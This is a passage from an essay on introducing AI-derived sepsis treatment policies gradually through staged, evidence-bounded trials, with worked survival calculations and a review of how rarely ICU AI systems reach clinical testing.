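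Some patients must receive a treatment before anyone can be confident about it, but that doesn't mean a hospital should adopt a promising policy for everyone. The estimated harm of waiting is only as reliable as the estimated benefit of the policy. In sepsis, both estimates come from the same kind of records that made a policy of giving no drugs look better than doctors' care.

A trial limits the loss whether B is better or worse than A. With 200 patients in each group, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in survival. If A saves 80% of patients and B saves either 90% or 70%, about 20 patients in the trial would die who would have lived on the better treatment. Choosing the worse treatment for the whole ward would lead to about 100 such deaths a year until somebody noticed.

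The ward can reduce the risk further by tying the number of patients at each stage to the evidence so far. Suppose it is willing to risk four extra deaths at each stage, in the bad case where B's true survival rate equals its lower confidence bound. The allowance is then

number of patients = 4 / (survival on A − lower bound for B)

With nine survivors out of ten, the exact 95% lower bound on B's survival rate is about 61%, compared with 80% for A. The ward can give B to about 20 patients. If 18 of them survive, the bound rises to 76% and the allowance rises to about 100. If 90 of those 100 survive, the bound is above 84%, so B's bound exceeds A's after 120 new patients. For C, the bound is zero and the allowance is five patients. The ward would want laboratory evidence or results from elsewhere before treating even those five.

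A real plan would need stricter bounds, because checking the results after every stage increases the risk of being misled by chance. It should also assign patients to A or B at random within each stage, in case the new patients differ from the old ones. The figure of four deaths can't be calculated, so someone has to choose it. Patients who consent to the trial, and the ethics committee that reviews it, have a better claim to make that choice than the developer of the policy. The same approach works for a policy that makes many decisions, with a cap on how far it may depart from the baseline. The cap is loosened as results come in.

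People cannot establish a policy's reliability for untried actions before they use it, so the original argument's conclusion that they should do so needs correcting. They can only establish enough to justify the next small step, and then learn from its results. The argument's other conclusion, that a policy should have less freedom where the evidence is thin, still holds and becomes more important, because it determines the size of each step. Current practice is also favored less, since the formula places no limit on B once B's lower bound is above A's survival rate.

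Gradual introduction depends on hospitals testing systems in clinical settings, which has seldom happened in intensive care. Berkhout and colleagues reviewed 1,263 studies of AI published between July 2020 and June 2024. Only 25, or 2%, put a system into a clinical setting: five ran it silently, without affecting care, five tested whether it was practical, and 15 measured its effectiveness. None of the 40 studies that used reinforcement learning got that far: 33 stopped at development, and seven tested the policy on outside data.
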